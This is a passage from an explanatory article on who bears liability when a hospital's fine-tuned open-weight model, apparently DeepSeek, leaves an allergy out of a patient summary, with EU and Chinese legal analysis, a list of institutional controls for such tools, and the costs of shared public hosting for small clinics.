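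| Only the fine-tuned model omits it | The hospital's fine-tuning |
| The draft included it but the signed version didn't | The doctor's editing |

Open weights make it easier for a hospital to investigate a failure, because it can keep the version of the model involved and test it. With a closed model, the vendor may have retired that version, and the hospital would have to rely on the vendor's account of what went wrong.

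#### Who pays?

The hospital or its insurer would most likely have to compensate the patient. The patient can claim against the hospital as the manufacturer of the summary tool without proving carelessness, and can also sue under national malpractice law. The hospital might argue that it provided a service, which the directive doesn't cover, but it did put software into use. The family doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the hospital owes the patient under the directive.

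The patient normally has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. Courts must ease this burden if the case is too technically complex for the patient to prove and a defect or causal link is likely. The patient doesn't have to explain how the model works. If the hospital defies a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court will presume that the tool was defective. The hospital may try to rebut any such presumption, but it will have little evidence to use without logs.

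The hospital couldn't avoid liability to the patient by blaming the original weights, because a manufacturer is also liable for defective components it built in. A person who only modifies an existing product can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part the modification didn't affect. That would be hard to prove after fine-tuning, and impossible here if the original model includes the allergy.

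The patient could also sue DeepSeek. The licence's disclaimer of liability has no effect against an injured person, but DeepSeek could argue that its release was not commercial, that the old directive applies, or that the hospital's design caused the fault. An injured person can usually also sue a foreign manufacturer's importer or EU representative, but there may be neither if the hospital downloaded the weights itself. If the hospital pays the patient and then tries to recover the money from DeepSeek, the disclaimer may well count against the hospital.

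If a European vendor fine-tuned the model and sold the finished tool, the vendor would instead be the manufacturer, and the hospital would answer mainly for its own mistakes in using it. China's Civil Code makes a hospital liable when it or its staff are at fault. It also lets a patient harmed by a defective medical device claim from either the manufacturer or the hospital. If the summary tool doesn't count as a medical device in China, the patient would probably have to prove fault.

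### Controls an institution needs

Most of the controls below are useful even where no law requires them:

1. **A named owner**, with the authority to refuse a launch. Otherwise the technicians may assume that the doctors are checking the answers, while the doctors assume that the technicians have tested them.
2. **A fixed version** of the weights, instructions, settings and record-fetching program. A change to any of them can change the answers, and nobody can investigate a version that no longer exists.
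3. **Tests on local data** before use and after every change. A developer's tests can't reveal the effect of one hospital's forms or one school's marking scheme.
4. **External guardrails**, because downloaded weights come without them. For facts that must never go missing, a simple program that copies a field is more reliable than a second AI model.
5. **Logs** of inputs, drafts, edits and versions, with strict limits on who can read them. Patients have three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable, and generally up to ten years after the product came into use, so six months of logs may not be enough.
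6. **Human review that can fail visibly.** Unless the institution measures how many planted errors its staff catch, a signature shows only that someone clicked a button.
7. **Incident reports**, including errors that staff caught in time. Three missing allergies on three wards look like bad luck until someone counts them together.
8. **A way to stop**, which staff have practised. They must be able to switch the tool off within minutes and still discharge patients or mark exams without it.

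An institution that buys a product should put the same points in its contract, which should name the underlying model and version, require notice before any change, give the institution access to its logs, and state who is the provider under the AI Act. The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms, which would help buyers without a specialist lawyer.

### Will small institutions give up on open models?

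The strongest objection to all this is the cost. Much of the work is the same for a clinic with 10 doctors as for a hospital with 1,000, so small institutions may buy a closed product and leave the work to the vendor. They could then no longer keep records on site, stay on a tested version or investigate faults themselves. The EU offers small companies simpler paperwork for high-risk systems, but its definition of a small company generally excludes publicly controlled organisations, such as municipal clinics.

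Shared public hosting could carry much of the load. A regional health authority or university could run one open-weight model for many institutions and maintain the filters, logs and tests. If the shared work costs *F* a year, each of *n* institutions pays

F ÷ n + local costs

Suppose the shared work costs €600,000 and the local work costs €20,000 per clinic. A clinic on its own would pay €620,000, but if 40 clinics shared a host, each would pay €35,000. Community health centres in Shanghai already have a similar arrangement, sharing East Hospital's Med-Go.

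Sharing has drawbacks. One bad update would reach all 40 clinics at once, and patient records would leave the building, though they would stay within the public sector. The EU's medical device exemption covers only tools that a hospital makes for itself and doesn't pass to another organisation, so a shared host would probably need full approval for a diagnostic tool. That takes money and time, but it would give every clinic a properly assessed product.

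Each clinic would still have to test the tool on some of its own records, make someone responsible for it and check that its doctors read what they sign. It would have to do most of this with a closed vendor's model too, so choosing one saves less work than it seems to.
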